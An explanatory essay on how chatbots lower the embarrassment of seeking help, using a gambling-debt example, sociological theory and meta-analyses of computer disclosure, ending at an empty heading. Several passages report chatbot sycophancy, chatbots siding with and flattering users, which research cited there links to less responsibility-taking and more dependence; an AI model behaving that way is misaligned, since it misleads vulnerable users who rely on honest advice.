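# Reduced social friction in AI use and the oversight of vulnerable users

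## Asking a machine instead of a person

People who want help with a personal problem have usually had to ask another person, such as a friend, relative, doctor or paid adviser. Psychologists call this help-seeking. Many people delay it or never do it because they worry about what the other person will think of them. An AI chatbot, a program that answers questions in ordinary language on almost any subject, gives them a way to avoid that worry. This could bring help to people who would otherwise have kept quiet, but it could also leave everyone around them unaware that anything is wrong.

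Gambling debt is a case where both could happen. Suppose a man in Britain has put £9,000 of online betting losses on two credit cards and has not told his wife. He could tell his sister, ring his bank or a free debt adviser, or type the whole thing into a chatbot at one in the morning. The charity GambleAware has published sentences that people in his position can use to start the conversation with a person, such as "I feel as though I'm maybe losing control of how often I'm gambling". Another is a question for a bank about how to set up a gambling block, which stops payments from the account to betting firms. That the charity wrote these lines suggests people find them hard to say. Some people do take money worries to a machine, according to the price-comparison company MoneySuperMarket, but a company's publicity is a poor guide to how common this is.

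### Social friction

Social friction is the discomfort and effort of dealing with other people, including embarrassment, disagreement and the risk that they will judge you. The gambler expects a lot of it from his sister and almost none from the chatbot.

Researchers differ on what counts as friction. Qi and Zhao (2026), in *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, compared questions typed to chatbots with questions posted on public forums. They count the mental effort of following a forum's written rules as social friction, along with the effort of observing its unwritten manners. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, use "friction" more broadly for the difficulty a person meets in pursuing a goal, often with frustration and correction. By this definition, a student who writes an essay alone and unaided meets friction. Interface designers use *design friction*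 to mean a delay or extra step added on purpose to make the user think. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) deals with this kind. A chatbot could have a lot of design friction and still cause the user no embarrassment.

Social friction can be useful as well as unpleasant. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," said Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote the commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026) for the journal Science, in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Myra Cheng, who led the research Perry was commenting on, made a similar point in an article from Stanford (2026), saying that AI "makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people", some of which does them good. The gambler's sister may well be angry that he lied to his wife.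 He would rather avoid that anger, but he might be better off hearing it.

### What may change when he asks a chatbot

The most obvious change is in whether he asks at all. Most studies of embarrassment measure one part of it, *fear of negative evaluation*, the worry that another person will think less of you. The usual questionnaire has thirty statements that respondents rate as more or less true of themselves. *Body dissatisfaction and smartphone addiction* quotes one of them: "I am frequently afraid of other people noticing my shortcomings." The standard definition, which *The role of personality traits* reproduces, includes avoiding situations where others might evaluate you. So if people with high scores ask for less help, that link is partly true by definition.

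Stigma, the social disapproval attached to a condition or behaviour, takes several forms, and a chatbot would probably not affect them equally. *Anticipated Stigma in Nursing* defines anticipated stigma as the expectation that others will devalue, judge or discriminate against you if you disclose the condition or behaviour. Self-stigma is the same disapproval turned inwards. If the gambler stays silent because he dreads his sister's reaction, a chatbot removes the obstacle. It helps much less if he despises himself and cannot bear to state the figure, since he still has to type it.

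If he does type it, whether that counts as a gain depends on what he would have done otherwise. If he would have told nobody, the chatbot has led to a request for help that he wouldn't have made. But he may have been about to call his sister, in which case the chatbot has replaced her. Researchers call this *displacement*, which means telling an AI something one would otherwise have told a person. Zohar and colleagues draw a similar distinction between AI as a supplement and AI as a substitute. They would not deny a companion chatbot to an 85-year-old widow without family or friends, who has few people for it to displace. Displacement is hard to measure because it depends on whether the user would otherwise have talked to someone.

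What he reveals may change too. *Self-disclosure* means sharing personal information about oneself. In front of another person, it competes with *impression management*, which means shaping what one says to look good to the listener. The gambler might tell his sister that he owes "a couple of thousand" and give the chatbot the true sum. But people don't necessarily disclose more to a private listener. Qi and Zhao distinguish confessing a problem from asking for facts, and they argue that a person who only wants facts may use the chatbot to skip the confession. The gambler can ask how to combine two credit card debts into one loan and never mention betting. A debt adviser would presumably want to know where the debt came from, because a new loan carries different risks for a man who is still gambling. A chatbot might ask the same question, or it might just explain loans.

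Once the gambler has an answer, he has to decide whether to trust it. *Overreliance* can mean accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, or depending on the AI more than is good for the user. Writers often leave the word undefined, as Zohar and colleagues do. The gambler would be overreliant in the first sense if he took out an unsuitable loan on the chatbot's advice, and in the second if the advice was sound but he came back to talk it over every night for three months and never rang anyone.

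Embarrassment could make him check advice more or less. The usual way to check advice is to ask someone else, which brings back the shame he was avoiding. But he can ask a chatbot what "default" means as often as he likes and challenge its answer without fear of seeming rude or slow. Other things discourage checking even in people who aren't embarrassed. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* describes how quick, polished wording can lead readers to trust an answer too early. Chatbots also tend to side with the user more than they should, which researchers call sycophancy.

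### Who else finds out

When the gambler tells his sister, her advice may be no better than the chatbot's, but she now knows about his problem and can follow it up. She can ask him in a fortnight whether he has rung the adviser, object when he says that one good weekend would clear the debt, and speak to his wife if things get worse. She did not have to volunteer for this role, because he gave it to her by asking. Her pressure may get him to a professional, and *How a concerned family member, friend or member of the public* offers expert guidance for people in her place. A former gambler whose story appears on the website of Money Wellness, a debt advice service, says that "once someone knows, they're there beside you". The service has an interest in publishing that, but it is easy to see why this would happen.

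Doctors, teachers and advisers become witnesses in the same way, and many have duties and powers that a sister lacks. They can also ask about things the person hasn't mentioned. In *Problematic gambling in municipal social work in Tampere, Finland*, a social worker argues for asking every client about gambling, so that no client has to find the courage to bring it up first.

*Oversight of a user* is the chance that a responsible person or system notices that the user is at risk and can act on it. (In AI safety, "oversight" more often means people supervising an AI.) A chatbot can give the gambler excellent advice without anyone taking on the sister's role. It may urge him to tell someone or give him a helpline number, and the company that runs it may scan conversations for signs of danger. These are attempts to provide some oversight, but someone who knows him will learn of the problem only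 if he or the company takes a further step.

Human witnesses fail too, so the chatbot should not be compared with an ideal sister. A real one might do nothing, tell the whole family, or lend him £2,000 that he then bets. People may also keep quiet because a witness can act on what they say. *Internalized Stigma and Help-Seeking Across Problems and Targets* points out that someone who admits to suicidal thoughts may fear that a professional will break confidentiality or have them admitted to hospital against their will. Someone with that fear will want to avoid a witness, however kind she is.

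How much a missing witness matters depends on how vulnerable the user is. A *vulnerable user* is someone for whom a bad answer is unusually costly or unusually hard to recognise, such as a child or a person in a mental health crisis. It is tempting to read this as a list of types of people, but the situation counts for as much. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms, has had to work this out for bank customers. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) treats vulnerability as a "spectrum of risk" on which every customer sits. Four things move a customer along it:

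- poor health, which includes addiction;
- life events such as bereavement, job loss or the end of a relationship;
- low resilience, meaning little capacity to absorb a financial or emotional shock, for instance because of heavy debt or a lack of anyone to turn to;
- low capability, such as weak literacy or little knowledge of money.

A year ago, perhaps none of these applied to the gambler. Now he probably has an addiction, certainly has too much debt, and has cut himself off from support by keeping his secret. His vulnerability also varies with the question. A bad film recommendation from the chatbot would waste his evening, but bad advice ten minutes later about whether to borrow more could lose him his house, even though the account and the user are the same.

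The FCA's definition of a vulnerable customer also treats the provider's conduct as part of the customer's risk, an idea that carries over well to AI. Under this definition, which the FCA kept in a later review, personal circumstances put the customer at unusual risk, and the risk is greatest when the firm takes too little care. The guidance expects staff to spot signs of vulnerability, make it easy for customers to disclose their needs, and record those needs so that colleagues can find them later. It also applies to firms with self-service digital channels, where customers may never meet a member of staff.

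### Embarrassment and the other reasons for using AI

At one in the morning, the debt adviser's office is closed and the gambler's sister is asleep, but the chatbot answers in seconds, perhaps for free. He might use it for those reasons alone. A useful test is to imagine that his sister is awake and can talk all night. If he would still rather type to the chatbot, embarrassment probably has something to do with it. If he would call her, the chatbot appealed to him because it was available, and a phone line staffed all night might serve him as well or better.

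Privacy is harder to separate from fear of judgment. A man may keep a secret because he dreads what his wife will think of him, which is fear of negative evaluation, or because he expects her to leave and take the children, which is fear of a consequence. He may also just dislike strangers knowing his business. *When People Reach Out that is When They're Desperate*, a study of gambling among Aboriginal people in Australia's Northern Territory, reports shame, the wish for privacy and distrust of mainstream services as separate reasons for avoiding professional help. The Behavioural Insights Team (2023), a British research consultancy, sorted the barriers to gambling support differently, with shame and stigma as one group. The other groups are whether people think the services are meant for them, whether they have heard of them, and whether they can get to them.

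Much writing about AI runs these reasons together, and the word "frictionless" makes it easy to do. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), about Chinese women who talk to an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, uses it for a companion that answers at once, is always on, asks for nothing in return and never mocks. Only the last of these clearly concerns judgement. Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, were more careful. They surveyed users of Ash, a chatbot built for emotional support, and sorted people's written reasons for avoiding or disliking therapy into shame or stigma, lack of access, and cost. Even so, their account of the theory puts privacy in with shame. One respondent did not want to discuss his or her life with someone they would have to meet regularly, and preferred to stay anonymous. That could be embarrassment or could be simple reserve, and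 the answer does not settle which. (Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash.)

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to predict which changes to expect and in whom, but not how large they will be. Before modern chatbots, researchers had people answer sensitive questions either on a computer or to an interviewer. These studies come close to isolating the effect of a human listener, but the computers did not give advice in return. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to talk to either a person or a machine, so they can identify what caused a difference. However, they usually have to work with short conversations and mild or imaginary problems.

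Surveys reach people with real problems, and they are the main way to learn whether users have told anyone else. But they rely on people's own accounts of why they acted, and Qi and Zhao note that learners seldom admit to avoiding a question out of embarrassment. Surveys of existing users also miss people who stopped using the chatbot or never tried it. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that, because they surveyed people only once, they cannot tell whether shame about therapy led people to Ash or whether using Ash changed how people saw therapy.

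Chat records hold what users typed, so they avoid the errors of self-report, but they would not show whether a gambler rang his sister the next morning. Court files sometimes contain such details because lawyers gather messages and testimony from the family. However, these files cover a small number of disasters, and a complaint gives only one side's version. People who test safeguards send a chatbot messages written to sound like a user in danger and record the replies. These tests can show whether the system detects the danger and what it recommends, but not whether a frightened person would have rung the helpline number it gave.

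## Theories of how embarrassment affects asking, telling and checking

### Goffman on embarrassment and saving face

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, used *face* to mean "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" by how he behaves in front of others. A man who has always been the sensible brother implicitly claims to be sensible whenever he talks to his sister. If he tells her about his gambling debts, he can no longer make that claim. Both of them will probably feel embarrassed, because in Goffman's view embarrassment spreads to everyone present.

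This kind of embarrassment needs an audience, real or imagined. Goffman treated getting flustered alone, over a task one fears botching, as a separate matter. A chatbot should therefore cause little embarrassment to a user who does not think of it as an audience. The user might still be embarrassed if he imagines someone else reading the conversation, such as his wife or an employee of the company that runs the chatbot.

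Asking for something is risky in itself. In Goffman's examples, someone who asks for a job, a loan or a hand in marriage presents himself as worthy to a person who may have good reason to disagree. The surest protection is to avoid the meeting, though people also send go-betweens for delicate business. A chatbot could serve either purpose. A gambler might use it to avoid ever facing his sister, or to draft a message that he then sends her. Goffman also noticed that people can bear humiliation more easily in front of someone they will never deal with again. If so, an anonymous helpline should offer some of the same relief as a chatbot.

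He thought embarrassment also had a use. Someone who is visibly flustered shows that he minds having fallen short and may do better another time. The gambler's sister can see him blush and may forgive him more easily for it.

### Missing cues and online disinhibition

In the early days of email, Kiesler, Siegel and McGuire (1984) argued in *Social Psychological Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication* that people restrain themselves less when they cannot see or hear one another. Nods, frowns, tone of voice and dress remind a speaker that others are listening and how important they are. Typed text carries few of these cues, so writers attend more to the message and less to the reader. At a terminal, Kiesler and her colleagues wrote, "it almost seems as though the computer itself is the audience". A manual at their university had to remind users that they were really addressing people. Chatbot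 users who forget about other people are much less mistaken, because a program is answering them.

If this account is right, people will ask more readily and say more when they type to an AI. The early evidence about asking was thin and came from colleagues of Kiesler's team, who had noticed that students were more willing to approach a professor for help by email than in person. *Reducing Social Context Cues* examined the idea at a Fortune 500 company, using questionnaires and real messages, and argued that email leads people to share new information as well as speeding up the information they already shared.

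In *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, Weisband and Kiesler (1996) considered another explanation, that people may tell computers more because they do not yet understand the risks. If so, the effect should fade as people gain experience, whereas an effect of missing cues should last as long as the cues are missing.

*The Online Disinhibition Effect* (Suler, 2004) describes six reasons why people say and do things online that they wouldn't in person. Suler was writing about people who meet other people online, so the last column of this table is an inference.

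| Factor | What Suler meant | Does it apply to a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Dissociative anonymity | Others do not know who is writing, so he can keep his words apart from the rest of his life | Partly. The account may carry his name, but nobody he knows is reading |
| Invisibility | Nobody sees him, and he sees no frown or sigh | Yes, for typed conversations |
| Asynchronicity | The reply comes later, so he need not cope with an immediate reaction | Hardly. The reply takes seconds, though he can close the window |
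| Solipsistic introjection | He reads the messages as a voice in his own head, which feels safer than talking to someone | Probably |
| Dissociative imagination | Online life feels like a game with its own rules | More for role-play than for debt advice |
| Minimisation of authority | Signs of rank are missing, so he speaks more freely | Unclear. There is no office or uniform, but he may regard the machine as an expert |

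Suler called the results *benign* when people share fears or show unusual kindness, and *toxic* when they turn to abuse or threats. A confession about gambling would be benign, but he warned that people who reveal things quickly may later feel exposed or ashamed.

Suler also rejected the idea that disinhibited people show their "true self". In his view, the gambler is no more himself when he types the full sum to a chatbot than when he understates it to his sister. If so, practising with a chatbot may not make it easier to talk to her. AURA Lab's *Online disinhibition effect* notes that Suler based the theory on observation of chat rooms, email and online communities. A later experiment by Lapidot-Lefler and Barak, in 2012, separated anonymity, invisibility and lack of eye contact.

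### The machine heuristic

The *machine heuristic* is the rule of thumb that machines are impartial and discreet, which people may apply without much thought as soon as they notice that they are dealing with a machine. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* describes an experiment in which S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the part about discretion. They asked 160 people to buy a plane ticket online through either a human or a machine agent, which then requested a credit card number. People who strongly believed that machines are trustworthy were more willing to give the number to the machine. The type of agent made no difference for people without that belief.

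The participants only reported what they intended to do, and disclosing a card number risks theft rather than shame. Still, the split between believers and non-believers matters because the two explanations predict different behaviour. If people open up because cues are missing, nearly everyone who uses a chatbot should open up to some degree. If the machine heuristic is the reason, non-believers should be as guarded with a chatbot as with a person. Sundar suggested that believers may assume machines do not gossip, and he warned that the people who run the machines could exploit that assumption. The company that stores the gambler's secret, for example, might have an interest in it.

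The theories also disagree about authority. Kiesler and Suler expected signs of rank to matter less on a screen, which should make people more willing to argue with what they read. But someone who thinks machines are impartial has a reason to argue less with a machine's answers.

### Whether a humanlike chatbot brings embarrassment back

Many chatbots now have voices, names and a memory of earlier conversations. Each theory gives a reason to expect some embarrassment to return, but the theories differ on which features would cause it. On the missing-cues account, the cause would be a face or a voice. On the machine-heuristic account, it would be anything that stops the user thinking of the system as a machine, which could be as small as a label. Goffman's work suggests looking at memory, because users have a reputation to keep up with a listener who remembers what they said. A text-only chatbot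 that brings up last month's losses could then be more embarrassing than a lifelike talking head that forgets everything.

*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short review of research on conversational interfaces, found some support for each view. In one study, people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. In another, people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to an "AI assistant". A user of a chatbot with no memory between sessions felt unjudged and compared using it to journaling. But other studies found that people disclose more when the chatbot acts much like a human by first disclosing something about itself, and Cox acknowledges that results on social presence conflict.

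The findings may conflict partly because the humanlike features were weak. Weisband and Kiesler mention an unpublished study in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people the way a real interviewer's presence did. Memory may also matter less than Goffman's account suggests. In the week-long study *Tailored to you* (2026), personalising a chatbot did not change how comfortable people felt asking it for advice. But ordinary requests for advice are a mild test, because the gambler might be happy for a chatbot to remember his taste in films and still dislike it remembering his debts.

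### A formula for choosing between a person and an AI

People also care whether an adviser is any good. Eric So of MIT, with Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago, combined this with fear of judgment in what they call the "competence-judgment gap", as Vereckey reports in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*. Their idea can take the form of a rule. A client chooses the AI when the extra judgment he fears from the human exceeds the extra competence he expects from the human:

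*J*(human) − *J*(AI) > *C*(human) − *C*(AI)

*C* is how competent the client thinks each adviser is, and *J* is how much judgment he expects from each. Both use the same scale, so a point of judgment puts him off as much as a point of competence attracts him. The client may be wrong about any of these quantities, but he acts on what he believes. *J*(AI) need not be zero. As So points out, the appeal of a machine disappears if the client worries that a human will eventually see what he typed.

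Suppose a human adviser scores 8 for competence and a chatbot scores 6, and a person subtracts the judgment he fears from each score. The chatbot then has the higher score when the difference in feared judgment is more than 2. If the gambler fears 5 points of judgment from a debt adviser and none from the chatbot, the adviser's score falls to 3 and he uses the chatbot. For a question about mortgage rates he might fear only 1 point, which leaves the adviser at 7, so he calls the adviser.

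Suppose five people fear 0, 1, 3, 5 and 9 points of judgment from the human and none from the AI, and the AI improves while the human stays at 8.

| AI's competence | Human's lead | Who chooses the AI, by judgment feared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 and 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 3, 5 and 9 |
| 7.5 | 0.5 | 1, 3, 5 and 9 |
| 8.5 | −0.5 | All five |

The most ashamed person switches to AI first, while it is still a poor adviser. By the last row, even the person with no shame has switched, because the AI seems better. Heavy use of AI for advice would then reveal little about embarrassment. Participants in So's study still rated human advisers as more competent, but Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people judged AI advisers more rational and trustworthy than another person. Some users may therefore already be close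 to the last row, where people choose AI even without shame.

The rule leaves out the option of telling nobody. If silence is worth 0, the person whose fear is 9 points would never ask the human, because asking is worth 8 − 9 = −1 to him. The AI gives him help he would otherwise have gone without. The other four would have asked the human, so when they switch, the AI displaces a human adviser. In this example, a better AI gives the first person better advice, but every additional user it attracts comes from a human adviser. That result assumes the AI is free of judgment and of some use from the start, and nobody knows how many real people resemble each of the five.

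The formula also lacks a term for support, which it would need to account for some people's choice to confide in a human. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) started from the expectation that people see humans as more judgmental than AI but also more supportive. Participants who chose to share an emotional experience with a human saw no difference in how judgmental the human and the AI would be, but they expected better support and advice from the human.

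### Perry's defence of friction and the reply to it

The formula counts friction only as a drawback, but Anat Perry argues in *In defense of social friction* that it also teaches people accountability and perspective-taking. When someone objects to what you did, you have to answer for it, and you learn how it looked to them. If an adviser always affirms you, you miss the chance to learn either.

Goffman's account of how people repair an offence helps to explain how this could work. He described four moves: a challenge, an offering, an acceptance and thanks. The gambler's sister tells him that he has lied to his wife for a year. He apologises and offers to let her look after his bank cards. She accepts, and he thanks her. To apologise, he has to see the lie as his family sees it, and by offering the cards he commits himself to handing them over. A chatbot could challenge him, but it can't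 properly accept his apology because he has not wronged it.

Perry was commenting on research about flattery, and told Scientific American that chatbots' subtle praise "makes us feel good". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that even one conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility. But hearing disagreement after asking a question is different from dreading to ask it. A chatbot could spare the gambler that dread and still tell him plainly that he owes his wife the truth. Perry's argument therefore gives chatbot makers a much stronger reason to build in more disagreement than to make users feel embarrassed.

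People don't reliably provide the friction she values, either. Goffman thought that in ordinary conversation people mostly let each other's claims stand, often without really agreeing. A tactful person chooses his words so that "the others' face is preserved even if their welfare is not". The sister, for example, might say that anyone can have a bad year, then change the subject.

A more serious objection is that friction silences people who need help, and some people face far more of it than others. Goffman wrote that a person who falls short of common standards of mind, body or morals is compromised in every encounter and "truly wears the leper's bell". He considered it reasonable for such a person to withdraw. One of his examples of avoidance, taken from Charles Johnson's 1943 book on segregation, is that middle- and upper-class Black Americans kept away from certain meetings with white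 people to protect the standing they claimed through their clothes and manner. Whatever those meetings might have taught, the burden fell on the Black Americans.

Status also affects how gently people disagree. Goffman quotes a senior British civil servant's cynical view that nobody need consider a junior clerk's feelings when removing him from his post, but that a Permanent Secretary's feelings are "a principal element in the situation". Weisband and Kiesler reasoned that patients and prisoners have more to fear from disclosure because their lives depend heavily on other people's decisions. They found that computers increased disclosure more among patients than among students or other adults, but said that other factors, such as patients' lower familiarity with computers, might explain the difference.

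Perry can accept much of this. People can't learn from friction in a conversation they never start, so the person in the example who fears 9 points of judgment misses no lesson by using an AI. Those who fear 3 or 5 points do miss one, because they would have spoken to a human and might have heard an objection. The weight of her argument against AI advice therefore depends on how many users are like them.

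### From less embarrassed to less critical

If people who feel less embarrassed also check answers less carefully, the link needs an explanation, because embarrassment affects what they are willing to say, while checking concerns what they are willing to believe.

Perhaps the gambler no longer has to justify himself. When he explains a debt to his sister, he has to make a case, and he may notice as he speaks that it makes no sense. In a study by So and his colleagues, people justified their behaviour to a human about twice as often as to an AI. But many justifications are excuses, and he may see his position more clearly if he stops making them. A simpler explanation is that nobody objects, although that has more to do with how the chatbot behaves than with how he feels.

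He might also conclude that the advice was sound because the conversation went easily and he feels better. Trusting advice does not always mean following it, however. Maier and colleagues' participants found the AI more convincing than a human adviser and also more sycophantic, yet their donations were no different. The machine heuristic, the belief that machines are discreet and impartial, may make someone both less embarrassed and less likely to check. An investigator would then see less embarrassment and less checking together, even if neither caused the other.

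There are good reasons to predict the opposite, that users should ask more questions if they can do so without embarrassment or annoying anyone. In the interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a participant called Jimmy said that asking people for help made him feel embarrassed, "like I owe them a favor". Another point from the interviews was that people grow impatient with too many questions and AI never does.

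They may also feel freer to disagree with a chatbot, because a human adviser can lose face too. Goffman noted that street salesmen exploit this: a reluctant customer may buy something just to spare the salesman humiliation. The gambler might nod along politely to a debt adviser he does not understand, but question a chatbot freely. But more questions do not always mean more scrutiny. He could use them all to ask for reassurance, and if the chatbot has misunderstood his debts, it may repeat the error each time.

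The closest evidence concerns a different embarrassment, being seen to rely on a machine. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an online experiment in which concern about how others saw them led people to disregard AI advice and do worse at the task, even though no money depended on others' opinion. Without an audience, people would presumably accept more AI advice, both good and bad. To test whether relief from embarrassment makes people careless, an experimenter would have to give them both kinds of advice and see whether those who feel less embarrassed become worse at telling the two apart.

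## Studies of help-seeking and computer disclosure before modern chatbots

Before modern chatbots, researchers tested whether fear of judgment stops people from asking for help and whether people disclose more to a computer than to a person. The research on help-seeking comes mostly from mental health care and education. Studies of computer disclosure began in the late 1960s with computerised medical interviews and later expanded to questionnaires about drugs, sex and crime.

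### Does embarrassment keep people away from help?

In Europe and the United States, between 52% and 74% of people with a mental disorder receive no treatment. Embarrassment is one possible reason, though researchers have found only a small and uncertain link between it and whether people go to a doctor or therapist.

Schnyder, Panczak and colleagues (2017), in *Association between mental health-related stigma and active help-seeking*, combined 27 general-population surveys with a total of 31,677 participants. They included only surveys that asked whether people had actually sought help, because far more people say they would seek help than ever do. They report the results as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who sought help divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio of 0.80 means the odds are a fifth lower among people with more stigma. For example, if 30 in 100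 people with little stigma sought help, about 26 in 100 of those with more stigma would.

The odds ratio for help-seeking was 0.80 for negative attitudes towards seeking help and 0.82 for looking down on people with a mental illness. For self-stigma, the measure closest to embarrassment, it was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.03, so there may be no link. Most of the self-stigma studies used a single question about how embarrassed the person would feel about getting help, which is a weak measure. Believing that the public looks down on mental illness had almost no connection with help-seeking (0.97), but people might care little about the public's opinion and still dread the judgment of their family.

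An earlier systematic review of 144 studies suggests that embarrassment can look important or trivial depending on whether a study measures willingness to seek help or actual help-seeking. The review reports effect sizes, which are the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Among one-off surveys, those that asked about attitudes or intentions had a median effect of −0.52, meaning that people with more stigma were less willing to seek help. In surveys that recorded what people had done, the median was close to zero. Nine of them linked stigma with less help-seeking and nine linked it with more.

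Stigma may therefore affect what people say they would do more than what they do. But a one-off survey could hide a real effect on whether people seek help. The people who are most unwell may feel the most shame and also most need a doctor, and treatment can itself bring stigma. Many people who had sought help would then feel ashamed, even if shame had delayed them for years.

When researchers ask people what kept them from seeking help, typically a little over a fifth mention shame or embarrassment, and about a third mention worries about confidentiality or others finding out. Figures from individual studies range from 4% to 73%. If every list of barriers had ten items, stigma would rank about fourth. Schnyder and colleagues also list barriers such as money, not seeing a need for help, and wanting to handle the problem alone. Someone who wants to handle a problem alone may not regard typing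 to a chatbot as asking for help, and so might use one readily for reasons unrelated to embarrassment.

### Students who do not ask

Experiments can test more directly whether an audience deters people from seeking help. In *Help Seeking*, Shapiro (1978) had people judge how neurotic others were and falsely told them that their judgments were poor. They could consult guidelines for help. Shapiro separately varied whether their performance was public and whether their use of the guidelines was public. People were most likely to seek help when their performance was public and the help was private.

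This suggests that people weigh two possible embarrassments, failing and needing help. They have more reason to seek private help when others are about to see them fail, because it could prevent that embarrassment without adding another. By this logic, the man with the gambling debts would be most tempted by a chatbot just before his wife was likely to see a credit card statement. But Shapiro's subjects had little at stake and got their help from written guidelines, so the experiment cannot show how they would have responded to a person who offered to help.

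In 1988, Karabenick and Knapp found that the students who were struggling most asked for help less often than those who were struggling moderately, and suggested embarrassment and low self-worth as reasons. In another study that year, they let students choose between help from a person and automated help from a computer, and pointed out the value of privacy when failure is likely. The idea that a machine might reach people who are too embarrassed to ask for help therefore predates modern chatbots by decades.

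Getting students to ask for help more often is not always an improvement, because the kind of help matters. Researchers distinguish *instrumental* help-seeking, in which a student wants help to understand something, from *executive* help-seeking, in which students "wish to have the task solved for them" (Texas State University). *Academic Help-Seeking and Achievement of Postsecondary Students* (Fong, Gonzales and Hill-Troglin Cox, 2023) combined 108 studies covering 37,941 students. Students' reports of seeking help when they needed it correlated very weakly with better results. The correlations were stronger, though still small to moderate, for particular types of help-seeking. Instrumental help-seeking and going to an instructor or another official source were associated with better results, while executive help-seeking was associated with worse results.

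They are also correlations. A student who is already lost may ask for the answer because he cannot follow the explanation, in which case the poor grades came first. Still, the distinction between asking for an explanation and asking for the answer is useful for thinking about chatbots, which will supply either. Asking a lecturer to explain a proof may make a student look slow, but asking her to write it out for him makes him look lazy too. If embarrassment discourages the second request more, removing it could cause the largest increase in the less useful kind of asking, though Fong and colleagues did not test this.

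The same difference arises outside education. The gambler could ask the chatbot how credit card interest builds up or which loan to take. The first answer would help him judge the next offer he sees, whereas the second would leave him relying on the chatbot to have assessed his finances correctly.

### How much more people tell a computer

Weisband and Kiesler combined 39 experiments, published between 1969 and 1994, that each compared a computer form with an interview or a paper form. On average, people disclosed more on the computer form, with an effect size of 0.33.

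On a hypothetical checklist of twenty embarrassing habits, where people's totals have a standard deviation of 3, an effect of 0.33 would mean that people at a computer admit to one more habit, on average, than the comparison group. The last column of the table converts the other results in the same way.

| Comparison | Effect size | Extra habits admitted on the imaginary checklist |
|---|---|---|
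| All 39 studies | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Without six studies with extreme results | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| Computer against face-to-face interview | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Computer against paper form | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Sensitive questions | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| Less sensitive questions | 0.16 | 0.5 |

The gap between the interview and paper results suggests that most of the benefit comes from removing the interviewer. A paper form does that too, so the computer adds only a little more. The effect was 0.29 for students and 0.16 for other adults, both smaller than the effect for patients. Being alone at the computer seemed to help, but that difference could have been due to chance.

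The effect shrank over the years. It was 0.63 in studies published up to 1982, 0.28 in the mid-1980s and 0.44 around 1990, and it fell again in the last three years covered. Weisband and Kiesler had expected the effect to shrink if people disclosed more because they were inexperienced with computers, but other results did not fit that explanation well. The effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better, than among other adults, and in one study computer scientists disclosed more than other people. Some of the early disclosures may have been mistakes, because many early programs did not let people go back and change an answer.

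*Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) compared surveys taken on a computer with surveys taken on paper. It combined 460 results from surveys that asked 125,672 people about drug use, sex, crime and being a victim of abuse. People were 1.19 times as likely to admit to a behaviour on a computer. For example, if 10% of people admitted on paper to using cocaine, about 12% would do so on a computer. The ratio was highest for sexual behaviour, at 1.29. For crime and abuse it was lower, and the difference between computer and paper could have been due to chance.

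In the American samples, the difference was larger for more sensitive behaviours, such as heroin use, than for smoking or drinking. It was also much larger when people answered alone than when others were taking the survey nearby. The effect declined during the 1990s, as Weisband and Kiesler would have expected, but rose again after 2000. People did not become less familiar with computers in those years, so growing familiarity cannot fully explain the trend.

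Other reviews found smaller differences between computers and paper. According to Gnambs and Kaspar, Richman and colleagues' 1999 meta-analysis found only small and mostly insignificant advantages for computers, but it dealt mainly with personality traits and scales of social desirability. Tourangeau and Yan (2007) had only ten samples for the same comparison and found a ratio of 1.08. They found a bigger difference between self-completed forms and interviews. Across seven studies, people typically reported illicit drug use 1.3 times as often on the forms as to an interviewer.

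Another meta-analysis from 2014, covering 51 studies with 16,700 participants, found almost no difference between paper and computer surveys on social desirability scales (an effect of −0.01). These scales contain statements too good to be true of most people, such as never regretting a decision, so someone who agrees with many of them is probably trying to make a good impression. The later studies in this set tended to be larger, so some of the big early effects may have been flukes from small samples. That could also explain part of the decline that Weisband and Kiesler observed.

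These findings can be reconciled, because people can confess more without boasting less. A student might describe himself as equally fair-minded on both forms but admit using cocaine only on the computer. A paper form also has no listener to impress, so there is little reason to expect a computer to do better. None of these comparisons between computers and paper contradicts the larger difference between a computer and a human interviewer.

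People who disclose more are not necessarily being more honest, since they can also exaggerate. Few researchers have checked answers against independent records, but most of those whom Gnambs and Kaspar cite found that computers made answers more accurate. In one experiment, Kreuter and colleagues compared former students' reports of their grades with university records and found that people concealed bad grades less often in a web survey than on the telephone. Another team compared reports of drug use with biological tests and found computer answers more accurate than paper ones. But Gnambs and Kaspar also cite evidence that anonymity leads people to admit to more while answering less accurately, perhaps because nobody can hold them to account.

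### Why people may say less in online conversation

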